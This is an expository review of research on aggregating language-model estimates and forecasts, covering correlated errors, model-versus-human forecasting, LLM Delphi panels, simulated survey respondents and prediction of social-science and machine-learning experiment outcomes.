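Each figure is the average miss divided by the true value, so 0.57 means a miss of 57%. Taking the median was the best method for every model, mainly because it discards failed calculations. Mixtral 8x7B gave 30 different answers for the number of marbles in a measuring cup, from 0 to 73,384, so there was no most common answer to choose. The highest came from reasoning that put the cup's volume at 3,844 cubic inches, when a US cup holds about 14. The median of the 30 was 81 and the true number was 62. GPT-4 had few such failures, and its median was hardly better than its greedy answer.

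The medians of the two 70B Llama models were slightly closer to the true answers than the students' median. But the difference is smaller than the standard error of each model's figure (about 0.12), and these were the best of ten models on only 15 questions. GPT-4's error was 1.00, the same as a judge would get by answering zero every time.

Chuang and colleagues also asked the models to predict 15 quantities that became known after their training, such as Ford's vehicle sales in the second quarter of 2024. Each question included the figure for the previous period. Seven of the nine models in this test had a median error of 8 to 10%, while repeating the earlier figure would have given an average error of 8.5%. The test therefore offers little evidence that the models could forecast these quantities.

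In a third test, the models predicted Kamala Harris's share of the 2024 presidential vote in each state, given the state's results since 1976. The best were off by about 5% of her actual share. When the researchers converted one small model's predictions into electoral votes, its median answers gave Donald Trump 194 and its greedy answers 176, but he won 312. Taking the median reduced the error but not the shared lean towards the Democrats. The models did worse on Germany's 2025 election, and the median helped less consistently there.

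### What thirty answers from one model are worth

Suppose N estimates of a quantity each have an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two estimates have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum has N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives

variance of the mean = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

If N answers each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N. More answers shrink only the second term. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) derives the same result for repeated model answers and adds the square of any constant bias to get the expected squared error. As with clustered samples, averaging N correlated estimates reduces variance as much as averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones.

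For example, suppose a single estimate of a device's cost typically misses by $100, and someone averages 30 of them.

| Correlation between errors | Typical miss of the average | Equivalent number of independent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $18 | 30 |
| 0.2 | $48 | 4.4 |
| 0.6 | $78 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | $95 | 1.1 |

People's errors are somewhat correlated too, so even 30 people provide less information than 30 independent estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a typical error correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, compared with an average of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human range comes from earlier research rather than from people answering the same 568 questions, and yes-or-no questions raise the correlation for both people and models. For example, if one person puts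 the chance of heads at 45% and another at 55%, both will miss by about 50 points in the same direction, however the coin lands.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi questions from 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured each error as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the answer to the true value, so an answer ten times too high or too low is off by 1. Across the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. At that correlation, 30 answers from one model are equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1, independent answers.

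A model's answers to any one question varied independently around a central value, as expected from random token selection. But this central value was usually much further from the truth than the answers were from one another. Averaging 30 answers therefore estimated the central value very precisely, but cut the error of a single answer by a median of only 1.7% across the models, and by 5.4% at most. If the answers had missed by the same amounts in random directions, averaging would have cut the error by 74 to 79%.

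All 15 models overestimated quantities below roughly two million and underestimated larger ones. The same compression appeared in the estimates of meals and burns, but here it explained only about 17% of the error that a model's answers shared. Faulty reference answers also explained little. An audit flagged 5.5% of them as possible mistakes, and removing those questions hardly changed the result. Models may have learned the same wrong facts from similar text, but Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test this.

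Their small gains seem to conflict with the marbles experiment, where taking the median cut some errors more than fiftyfold. Much of the difference comes from how error is measured. Chuang and colleagues measured it as a multiple of the true value, so an answer of 73,384 marbles for a cup that holds 62 has an error of 1,183. One such answer among 30 adds 39 to the average error of a single answer, and discarding it greatly reduces the measured error. In powers of ten, the same answer is off by 3.07 and adds only 0.1. When Fortuna and Bertalanič put the marbles questions to 14 models and measured error in powers of ten, averaging 30 answers cut the error by a median of 2.1%. It cut one model's error by 22%, so models that often get the arithmetic wrong can still gain substantially.

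In the same data, errors from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so about 59% of the variance was common to all the models, 32% was specific to each model, and 9% was noise. Averaging unlimited answers from one model removes only the noise, so it is worth about 1.3 single answers from different models. In the Dutch casino contest, unlimited guesses from one player were worth single guesses from 1.5 people. Two answers from one model are worth 1.13 answers from different models, close to the 1.11 people that *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives for two guesses made by one person in a single sitting.

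Raising the temperature makes a model's answers differ more, as a long wait may do for a person's guesses, but it changed the error of the averaged answers by about 1% at most.

None of the 15 models was a leading commercial system. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) put eight estimation questions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 960 prompts. Averaging answers within and across models cut the mean percentage error by up to 37 percentage points. The usual gain may be much smaller, because 37 points was the largest gain among the strategies they tried, there were only eight questions, and a few extreme answers can dominate the mean percentage error.

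### Mixing different models

Averaging one model's answers doesn't remove the model's own error. Combining several models can reduce it, but the gain is limited because different models' errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.591, 30 answers from 30 different models would be worth about 1.7 independent ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a team of five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams that each used only one of those models. But in 4,928 comparisons, no mixture was significantly better than a team made up entirely of the mixture's most accurate model.

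*Wisdom of the Machines* by Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) mainly argues that a mixture of models is still useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best. In June 2025, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL 72B and Llama 3.2 11B used photographs to estimate the body weight of 100 people, the weight of 100 small objects and the price of 100 products on Amazon's Canadian site. No model was the most accurate throughout. For one photograph, for example, two of them guessed a person's weight too low and Llama too high, and the median of the three came closest.

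Across the three tasks, the median of the three models' temperature-zero answers had the lowest average percentage error. For the two weight tasks, the researchers also sampled each model 75 times per photograph at various temperatures, which cost more and did not significantly improve the results.

The finding that the median beat 68% of individual answers is weaker than it sounds, because the median of three answers is always one of the three. For prices, where each model answered once, the median beat 69% of answers without the product's title and 71% with it. If only strictly closer answers count as better, a model picked at random from the three would score 67% on the same measure, since on average one of the three answers would be closer than its own.

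Better information helped far more than a bigger crowd. Adding the product's title cut the average price error from 88% to 45%, because a picture often doesn't show exactly what the product is. Adding a person's height or an object's dimensions made no significant difference. No people judged the same photographs, so the study can't show whether the three models together would estimate weight as accurately as nurses and doctors do.

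Which models are mixed matters because some share more of their mistakes than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares several hundred models on multiple-choice questions and finds that two models are more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they have the same developer or architecture, or are similar in size. Accurate models also agreed on their errors more than weak ones did. If that holds for numerical estimates, mixing will help less as models improve. In the Fermi data, however, models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

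Each added model soon improves the combined answer very little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates that nine models labelling pairs of sentences were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and that adding more similar models could never raise this above 2.6. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) proposes choosing models by how differently they reason, because models with different brand names may still make the same errors.

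### Model crowds against human forecasters

Researchers have most often compared model crowds with human crowds on yes-or-no questions about the future, where each forecast is a probability. They usually grade the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

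In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked 12 models 31 questions from a 925-person tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus between October 2023 and January 2024. They asked each question three times per model, within two days of its opening, and took the median of all the answers. They compared this with the site's median human forecast from the same time. The model crowd scored 0.20 and the human crowd 0.19, with no significant difference (p = 0.85).

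With 31 questions, only a large difference would have been detectable. The researchers also tested whether the two crowds were equivalent, treating any difference below 0.081 as negligible. That margin is very wide, because a forecaster who always said 50% would have scored only 0.06 worse than the human crowd. The models' average forecast was 57%, although only 14 of the 31 events happened, and combining the models did not remove this shared bias towards "yes". GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the crowd of models that included it, though its score was not significantly different from those of most other models.

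In a second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 each made a forecast, then revised it after receiving the human median. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's original forecast with the human median did slightly better, scoring 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

The models did much worse in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, July 2026). Douven gave 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several small ones, questions from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money and the price serves as a probability. The models could not search for news, so he compared each one with the market price at its training cutoff.

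| Model | Training cutoff | Questions already settled by then (of 208) | Model's score | Market's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | March 2023 | 0 | 0.413 | 0.230 |
| GPT-5.4 | September 2024 | 27 | 0.347 | 0.204 |
| Gemini Flash | January 2025 | 92 | 0.286 | 0.142 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | 156 | 0.273 | 0.132 |
| Average of all 15 | – | – | 0.266 | 0.132 |

At the latest cutoff, August 2025, the average of all 15 models had twice the market's score (lower is better). About three-quarters of the questions had settled by then, and for those the matched price is the closing price, which reflected nearly all available information. The earlier cutoffs are a fairer test of forecasting, and the market still clearly won there. GPT-5.4 had about 1.7 times the market's score.

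Models can also seem more accurate than they are on questions that settled before their training cutoffs. Douven calls this kind of leakage "contamination". Models were right more often on questions from before their cutoffs, by 5 to 26 percentage points. To avoid this, he set aside 94 questions that settled after 1 September 2025, later than any model's cutoff. On the full set, the average of the small models scored 36% worse than the average of the large commercial models. On the 94 questions the gap was 9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth. Some of these changes may not be due to leakage, because this before-and-after comparison has the weakness that Zhang and Stadie found.

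On the clean questions, the average of the 15 models scored 0.313, worse than answering 50% every time.

Douven attributes the conflict with Schoenegger and colleagues' results to the human baseline. The crowd in that study consisted mostly of volunteers giving an early forecast, much as the models did. A prediction market is harder to match, because informed traders bet repeatedly and react to news and to one another's bets. A model crowd could therefore match the volunteers and still forecast much worse than the traders.

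That explains why the human side did better in 2026 but not why the models did worse. The 2023 model crowd beat the 50% baseline, but Douven's newer models did not. The two groups of models received different questions and different information. In 2023 the models received a detailed background text, forecast events at most a few months away, and in three cases could search the web. Douven's models received a single sentence and an instruction to think briefly, and some of the events happened more than a year after the models' training ended. A fair comparison of model crowds with markets would give the models the same news that traders had that day.

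Douven also trained two programs on the 160 older questions to combine the models' forecasts. The simpler one, a logistic regression, scored 0.241 on the clean questions. It gave larger weights, whether positive or negative, to models whose errors differed from the rest, which fits the theory that crowds gain from members with different errors. The size of a model's weight had almost nothing to do with its accuracy. Nine of the 15 models had negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

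The combined forecasts may have improved largely by pulling overconfident models back towards the middle. A formula that uses only the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku's forecasts scored nearly as well, at 0.243. Its output always stays between 27 and 73%, so it can't be very wrong, and its score is close to that of a constant 50% forecast. The logistic regression beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions.

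### Panels that discuss their estimates

Organisations that need a number nobody can measure, such as the chance of a reactor accident, often use the Delphi method. Experts estimate the number separately and explain their reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds. A study typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced the experts and the facilitator with language models. The five panellists were all the same model, each given a different persona, a description of a role such as malware analyst or compliance officer.

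Lorenz and Fritz could check accuracy only where the outcome was known. They gave the panels other AI agents' results on three cybersecurity benchmarks and asked them to predict how often a given agent would succeed. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other agents was off by 12 to 20 points. This is good evidence that the models can estimate how an AI agent compares with others. It is little evidence about the Delphi method, because the panellists answered once without seeing one another's answers, and no human experts took the same test. When the researchers hid the agents' names, the predictions were close to useless.

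Estimates of real risks could not be checked against outcomes, so they could only be compared with the estimates of human experts. Two human panels had estimated the probability that an attacker using a language model would succeed in developing malware. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of them by 5.0 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.1's panel differed from the same one by 12.8. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, and nobody knows which was closer to the truth. GPT-5.1's panel must therefore have been at least 11.6 points from the other human panel.

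Both models' median estimates of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets by 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimetres, while the human experts' median was 120 millimetres. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

One question about ransomware shows how a panel from a single model can share a mistake. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay, and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The human experts started from $550,000. In both model panels, four of the five panellists started from $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000, because the question could also be read as asking for the average over all victims. The group discussion made this worse, as the one Claude Opus 4.1 panellist that had started from the experts' reading cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after receiving the summary. Once Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every panellist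 started within 6% of $550,000.

On the ransomware questions, changing the persona moved a first-round estimate by 2.4 points on average, and changing the model moved it by 4.8. After the discussion, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points while the gap between models stayed at 4.4. The panel's final agreement is therefore a poor measure of how certain its estimate is. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar pattern on Fermi questions, where three rounds of debate reduced the spread within a team by 93% but its members' shared error by less than 1%. Models that revised their answers without seeing other models' answers improved at least as much.

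Human groups get more from talking. In the chatroom experiments by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, the average of the answers agreed on by eight groups, 32 people in all, was much closer to the truth than the average of 32 individual guesses. Groups told to break the problem into parts did better than 73% of their members' first guesses, compared with 63% for groups told to combine those guesses. Breaking up the problem also helped people who worked alone, but they improved by only 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.69 for people who did it in a group.

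People in a group can correct one another because they know different things. One may remember how tall a storey is and another how many steps a staircase has. Copies of one model don't have different facts to exchange, and they already break problems into parts when they reason step by step. Giving each copy different documents to read before the discussion would imitate a human group more closely, but the panellists in *Scalable Delphi* all read the same briefing.

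## Predicting the results of experiments

Nobody could check most of the numbers that the Delphi panels produced. Experiments make a better test, because forecasters can predict a result before researchers measure it. They usually predict a treatment effect, which is the difference in average outcome between people who received something (a message, a drug, a course) and people who didn't. If support for a carbon tax averages 54 out of 100 among people who read a leaflet and 50 among people who didn't, the leaflet's effect is +4 points. To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation of the answers to get Cohen's d. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the leaflet's d is 0.2.

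### Simulated respondents

A researcher can describe an experiment to a language model and ask it to predict the effect, as they would ask an expert, or have the model answer the survey in place of the participants. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used the second method in a 2026 study in Nature. They gathered 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The experiments were preregistered, meaning the original researchers had filed their plans before collecting data.

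GPT-4 received a description of a hypothetical American, the text that one group in the experiment had read, and the survey question, and it answered as that person might. The researchers repeated this for a representative sample of hypothetical people in each group, then subtracted one group's average answer from the other's to get a predicted effect. In the leaflet example, GPT-4's respondents might average 56 without the leaflet and 64 with it, for a predicted effect of +8. Their support for the tax is 6 points too high without the leaflet, but that error appears in both groups and cancels in the subtraction. The leaflet group's answers are a further 4 points too high, which doesn't cancel, so the prediction is twice the real effect.

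Bickley, of the School of Economics and Finance at Queensland University of Technology, wrote in a commentary on the study that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, predicting them to be around twice their real size.

The model was much better at distinguishing strong effects from weak ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues from the same project, found a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects across a slightly different set of 476. The published study again found a strong correlation, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Both sides' predictions were averages, so neither had an unfair advantage from averaging. However, the people forecast what others would do, while the model simulated those others.

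The average of GPT-4's predictions and the human forecasts was more accurate than either alone, as one would expect if people and the model were wrong about different experiments.

GPT-4 might have read about some of these experiments during training, so Hewitt and colleagues looked separately at unpublished studies and found a correlation of 0.90. Recall of published results can't explain that correlation. The published study repeated the check with experiments that were neither published nor publicly posted by the model's training cutoff, and the correlations stayed high. The difference between 0.85 and 0.90 means little, because the two figures come from different experiments and some experiments are easier to predict. The check is also probably more reliable here than it is for news forecasts, because a model's knowledge of how Americans react to a leaflet does not go out of date in a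 few months.

Predictions from several openly available models also correlated well with the results. This helps anyone who wants to repeat the work, since OpenAI can change or retire GPT-4 without notice.

The second, harder test used 15 megastudies, which are very large experiments that each compare many interventions on the same outcome, such as twenty different text messages meant to get people vaccinated. Across the 606 effects in these studies, GPT-4's correlations with the actual results were lower than in the first test, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

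Part of that drop could come from noise in the measured effects, which limits how accurate any forecaster can be. With 200 people in each group, the standard error of an effect size d is about 0.1. If the true effects in a collection have a standard deviation of 0.2, then even predictions that matched every true effect would have a correlation of only √(0.04 ÷ 0.05), or 0.89, with the measured effects. If the true effects are closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.1, this maximum correlation falls to 0.71. Twenty messages with the same purpose probably differ less in their effects than 70 unrelated experiments do. But megastudies usually have bigger groups, which raises the maximum.

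*Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) used GPT-4 in place of the participants in 154 psychology experiments from leading social science journals, and reports that the model replicated 76% of the main effects. This percentage doesn't measure whether the effects were the right size.

### GPT-4 and 119 researchers

In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), the model forecast the effects directly, as the human experts did. The experiment tested how people judge men and women who get angry at work. Independent teams wrote 27 versions of it, using videos, audio recordings, written stories and a graphic novel, and 7,665 people from 23 countries took part. Each participant rated one person on six characteristics, including competence, warmth and dominance. Combining the six ratings with the gender of the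 angry person and the gender of the participant gave 24 effects to predict.

In total, 119 researchers had predicted 24 experimental results and were paid for accuracy. In 2023, Lippert and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the same results 50 times, and asked the older GPT-3.5 as well. They also collected forecasts from 223 members of a university subject pool in Auckland, most likely students. The results were still unpublished, so neither model could have learned them.

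| Forecasters | Squared error, median individual | Squared error, average individual | Squared error, pooled | Correlation with results, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119 researchers | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 (50 answers) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 (43 usable answers) | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Subject pool, first group | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Subject pool, second group | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.84 |

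GPT-4 did about as well as the researchers on nearly every measure. A typical GPT-4 answer was as good as a typical researcher's, and its worst answer was much better than the worst researcher's (a squared error of 0.39 against 3.33), so its average error was lower. Pooling the answers gave the researchers a slightly lower error and GPT-4 a slightly higher correlation. These last two differences don't mean much, because the data cover only 24 effects from one experiment.

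Averaging reduced the researchers' squared error by about 90% and GPT-4's by about 70%. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a far smaller reduction when they averaged one model's answers to Fermi questions, where almost all of the error was common to every answer. The most likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4's answers varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 0.64 for a single effect, perhaps because it had not memorized a figure. The benefit of averaging repeated answers seems to depend on the question, and anyone can find out by asking a few times and looking at the spread.

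Lippert and colleagues point out that the correlations of 0.87 and 0.89 come largely from differences between the six characteristics, which makes them less impressive than they look. Anyone who expects an angry person to seem more dominant and less warm than a calm one will get a good part of the pattern right. The researchers did badly on the harder question of whether people judge angry women more harshly than angry men. They expected a clear backlash against women, as a well-known earlier study had found, but it did not reliably appear.

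Forecasts can correlate strongly with the results and still be far off in size. In the subject pool, the first group's pooled forecasts had the highest correlation of all, 0.92, but their squared error was more than six times that of the researchers. It was even higher than that of GPT-3.5, whose forecasts were almost unrelated to the results.

Lippert and colleagues then let the first group consult a GPT-4 chatbot and the second group search the internet. The median squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23 with the chatbot, a statistically significant improvement, and from 0.30 to 0.28 with the internet, which was not significant. The difference between the two improvements was not significant either. Most people with the chatbot still did much worse than GPT-4's own typical answer, which had an error of 0.09, so they would have improved more by using its predictions for all 24 numbers.

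### Good ranking, wrong size

Correlation doesn't depend on scale. If someone doubles every forecast, the correlation with the results and the order of the predicted effects stay the same. A forecaster can therefore know which messages work best without knowing how well any of them works.

A model that ranks every effect perfectly but predicts exactly twice its real size scores no better on squared or absolute error than a forecast of "no effect" for every experiment. If the real effect is 4 points, the model predicts 8 and misses by 4, and the forecast of no effect also misses by 4. Any further mistake makes the model's score worse than that of the "no effect" forecast.

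A linear rescaling can correct this if some measured results are available. Suppose a model has predicted the effects of four messages, in points on a 100-point scale, and researchers have since run the experiment.

| Message | Predicted effect | Measured effect | Rescaled prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 2.2 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 3.8 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 4.6 |

The predictions average 6 and the measured effects average 3. To fit a line with the measured effects on the vertical axis, multiply each prediction's distance from 6 by the matching effect's distance from 3 and add the results, which gives 8 + 0 + 0 + 8 = 16. Then divide by the sum of the predictions' squared distances from 6, which is 16 + 4 + 4 + 16 = 40. The slope is 0.4. The line has to pass through the two averages, so its intercept is 3 − 0.4 × 6 = 0.6, and

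rescaled prediction = 0.6 + 0.4 × original prediction

The original predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, but their RMSE was 3.6 points, worse than the 3.3 points from predicting zero every time. The rescaled predictions have the same correlation and an RMSE of 0.6 points. This RMSE overstates the method's accuracy, because the line was fitted to the same four messages. The fair use of the line is to correct the prediction for a new message. For example, if the model predicts +12 for message E, the corrected forecast is 0.6 + 4.8, or +5.4.

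The intercept can be a problem because it turns a prediction of no effect into one of +0.6. When there are few past results, it may be safer to force the line through zero and multiply each prediction by a single factor. For these four messages, the factor is 0.48 and the RMSE is 0.7, nearly as good as with the intercept. Both corrections are fitted to one model, one prompt and one kind of outcome, so a correction learned from opinions about taxes may not work for voter turnout.

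Whether any of this is necessary depends on how the forecast will be used. A charity choosing one of ten leaflets needs only the ranking. A ranking is also enough for someone who wants to do harm, and Bickley notes that Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccines. But a researcher deciding how many participants to recruit needs to know the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, a study needs about 390 people per group, and for d = 0.1 it needs about 1,570. If the forecast is 0.2 but the true effect is 0.1, the researcher will recruit a quarter of the people needed and have only about a 29% chance of detecting the effect.

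The reason GPT-4 overestimates is less clear. One possible reason is that simulated respondents always take in the whole message, whereas real participants skim. If a leaflet moves careful readers by 8 points and half of the participants don't read it, the measured effect is 4 points. Another possibility is that simulated people differ from one another less than real people do. Dividing a correct 4-point effect by a standard deviation of 10 instead of 20 gives a d of 0.4 instead of 0.2. This explanation applies only if researchers divide by the standard deviation of the simulated answers.

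The published literature may also contribute to the error. Journals prefer clear results, so published effects tend to be larger than those found in replications, and models learn from the published ones. The 119 researchers, who had read some of the same papers, made a similar mistake about angry women. If the literature is the cause, pooling experts' predictions with models' won't remove the error, because both share it.

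### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Checking a predicted effect requires a real experiment, which people hope to avoid by simulating one. So they often make the easier check of whether the simulated answers resemble those of real people. Li and Ji (2026) argue in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* that this resemblance does not show that the predicted effect is accurate.

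A model whose answers are closer to people's real answers can still be worse at predicting an experiment's effect. Suppose average support for a policy is 60 without a message and 62 with it, an effect of +2. One model's simulated respondents average 70 and 72, which is 10 points too high in each group but gives the correct effect. Another model's simulated respondents average 58 and 64, which is only 2 points off in each group but gives an effect of +6, three times the real one.

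Li and Ji tested how often this happens, using a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries and 11 interventions. They gave each of three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) the profile of each real participant and asked it to predict that person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action, converted to a 100-point scale. For comparison, they fitted two ordinary regressions to the same outcomes and background facts.

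| Method | Average miss on one person's answer | Average miss on a treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, basic prompt | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Language models, shown similar people's answers | 22.8 to 25.0 points | Worse than basic in 8 of 9 comparisons |
| Language models, reasoning from a psychological theory | Mixed | 5.4 to 5.8 points |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

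The models predicted individual answers nearly as well as the regressions did, but their errors in predicting the effects of interventions were about twice as large as the regressions' errors. If an intervention moves opinion by 4 points, a prediction that is off by 9 points can get even the direction wrong.

The choice of prompt is more worrying. Li and Ji chose their prompts as a practitioner would have to, by simulating the answers of people who had received no intervention and comparing them with the real ones. Showing the model how similar people had answered gave the closest match for all three models. But it made the predicted effects of interventions less accurate in almost every case, and Claude 3 Haiku's error on environmental action rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. The prompt that most improved the predicted effects asked the model to reason from a person's values to their beliefs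 and then to what they feel obliged to do, though the test on individual answers did not consistently select it. The predicted effects were hardly more accurate in countries where the simulated answers were closer to the real ones (a rank correlation of 0.10).

Actions were the hardest outcome to predict, and the models seem to have derived them from attitudes. The correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was only 0.11 among the real participants, but among simulated respondents it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the theory-based one. Li and Ji also rewrote some of the interventions. When they reversed the argument of a message about scientific consensus, GPT's predicted effect on belief dropped by about 4.5 points, as it should. When they removed the message's persuasive force, its predicted effect on action rose by about 3.5 points, though it should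 have fallen.

The models in this test were small and cheap, and stronger ones may well do better. Li and Ji repeated the test on two other international experiments with 20,785 participants and again found no consistent link between realistic answers and accurate predictions of effects. These results don't contradict Ashokkumar and colleagues, who compared predicted effects with measured ones, as Li and Ji want. But accurate predictions on American survey questions are weak evidence that models can predict what people in another country will do after the survey.

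A funder could use an estimate of how much real data a simulation replaces. Gao and colleagues extend their equivalent sample size, described earlier for wages and home ownership, to treatment effects. Nobody observes the same person both with and without the treatment, so predictions cannot be scored against each person's true effect. They therefore replace each person's outcome with a transformed one. In the standard version, for an experiment that assigns people by coin toss, the transformation multiplies treated people's outcomes by 2 and everyone else's by −2. If treated people average 62 and the others 60, the transformed outcomes average 124 and −120, and the average of the two is 2, which is the effect. A language model and a statistical model can then both predict the transformed outcomes, and the equivalent sample size is the number of participants the statistical model needs to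 do as well as the language model. The transformed outcomes are extremely noisy, so the method needs a large experiment to tell two predictors apart.

### Predicting machine-learning experiments

Survey effects depend on how people react, whereas a machine learning experiment usually tests a change to a program and measures the result as a score. A good forecast saves money because a language model may propose a hundred changes in a minute, and testing each one may take hours of training.

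*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models than the social science studies did. The researchers took eight old competitions from the website Kaggle, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs and predicting taxi fares, and started each with a mid-ranking solution. Three models then proposed changes and carried them out. In a competition to identify the author of a passage, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed averaging the starting program's predictions with those of a second program, which lowered the error score from 0.432 to 0.361. The researchers asked for changes that would improve the solution in half of the cases and worsen it in the other half, so that the results would include both gains and losses. After they dropped failed runs, 269 ideas remained.

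Five models then received the task, the current program and its score, the idea and the exact changes to the code, and each predicted the new score. To put eight scoring systems on one scale, Bansal and colleagues divided every change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the score changes on that task.

| Model | R² | Slope of predictions on results | Slope of results on predictions | Right direction |
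|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 69% |

The best model, Opus 5.5, accounted for about half of the variation in results. Bansal and colleagues use this share, R², to estimate how good a model's top-ranked idea is. If predictions and results follow a bell curve, the top-ranked idea beats the average idea by, on average, √R² times as much as the best idea does. This ratio is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3.

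Every model underestimated large changes. When an idea moved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2σ. But the differences between its predictions were still too large, which is similar to the social science result, where GPT-4 predicted effects that were too large. The fourth column of the table, which is calculated from the two before it, shows that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change 1σ larger, the real change was only 0.8σ larger. Scaling the predictions up would therefore make them worse. Shrinking them would improve them, by a fifth for Opus 5.5 and by about a third for most of the others. As with the meal portions, an uncertain forecaster should predict a narrower range than the real one, and these models did not narrow theirs quite enough.

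R² varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for spotting toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. With only eight tasks, the average depends a good deal on which ones were chosen. The paper calculates its margins of error by resampling ideas, but resampling whole tasks would be fairer and would probably give wider margins. Most ideas also hardly changed the score, so R² depends heavily on a small number of large changes.

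More reasoning helped the strong models, with Opus 5.5 going from 0.35 at the lowest setting to 0.49 at the highest. The models showed no sign of favouring their own ideas. Bansal and colleagues also had two models carry out each other's proposals. For 58 of 66 ideas, the two models' results were within 0.25σ of each other, so the ideas mostly determined the outcome.

Two features of the design probably made the task easier than real research. The competitions are old and popular, so the models' training data likely included discussions of what works on them, although the outcome of each particular change was new. The proposals also included ideas meant to hurt performance, which a research team wouldn't ask for. When all the proposals are meant to help, their results are closer together, and it is harder to tell which are better.

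Nobody asked people to predict the same 269 results, so an R² of 0.49 can't be called better or worse than an experienced engineer.

A neuroscience study by Luo and colleagues compared language models with human experts, but on two-way choices rather than numerical predictions. Participants saw two versions of a study's abstract, one with the real result and one with an altered result, and had to pick the real one. The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* reports that the models were right 81.4% of the time and 171 neuroscientists 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. An 18-percentage-point lead over people with an average of ten years' experience is large, but the test doesn't measure how accurately either group can predict the size of an effect.

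### What the model knows before it sees any data

In these studies, models predict the direction of an effect, or which of several effects is largest, better than they predict an effect's size. Experiments in *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) help to explain why. The researchers gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, rows from 20 scientific tables and asked them to predict the value in the last column. One table might list the dimensions of concrete beams and the force that broke each one. By including or hiding the column names, the researchers could measure what the models already knew about the subject separately from what they learned from the numbers.

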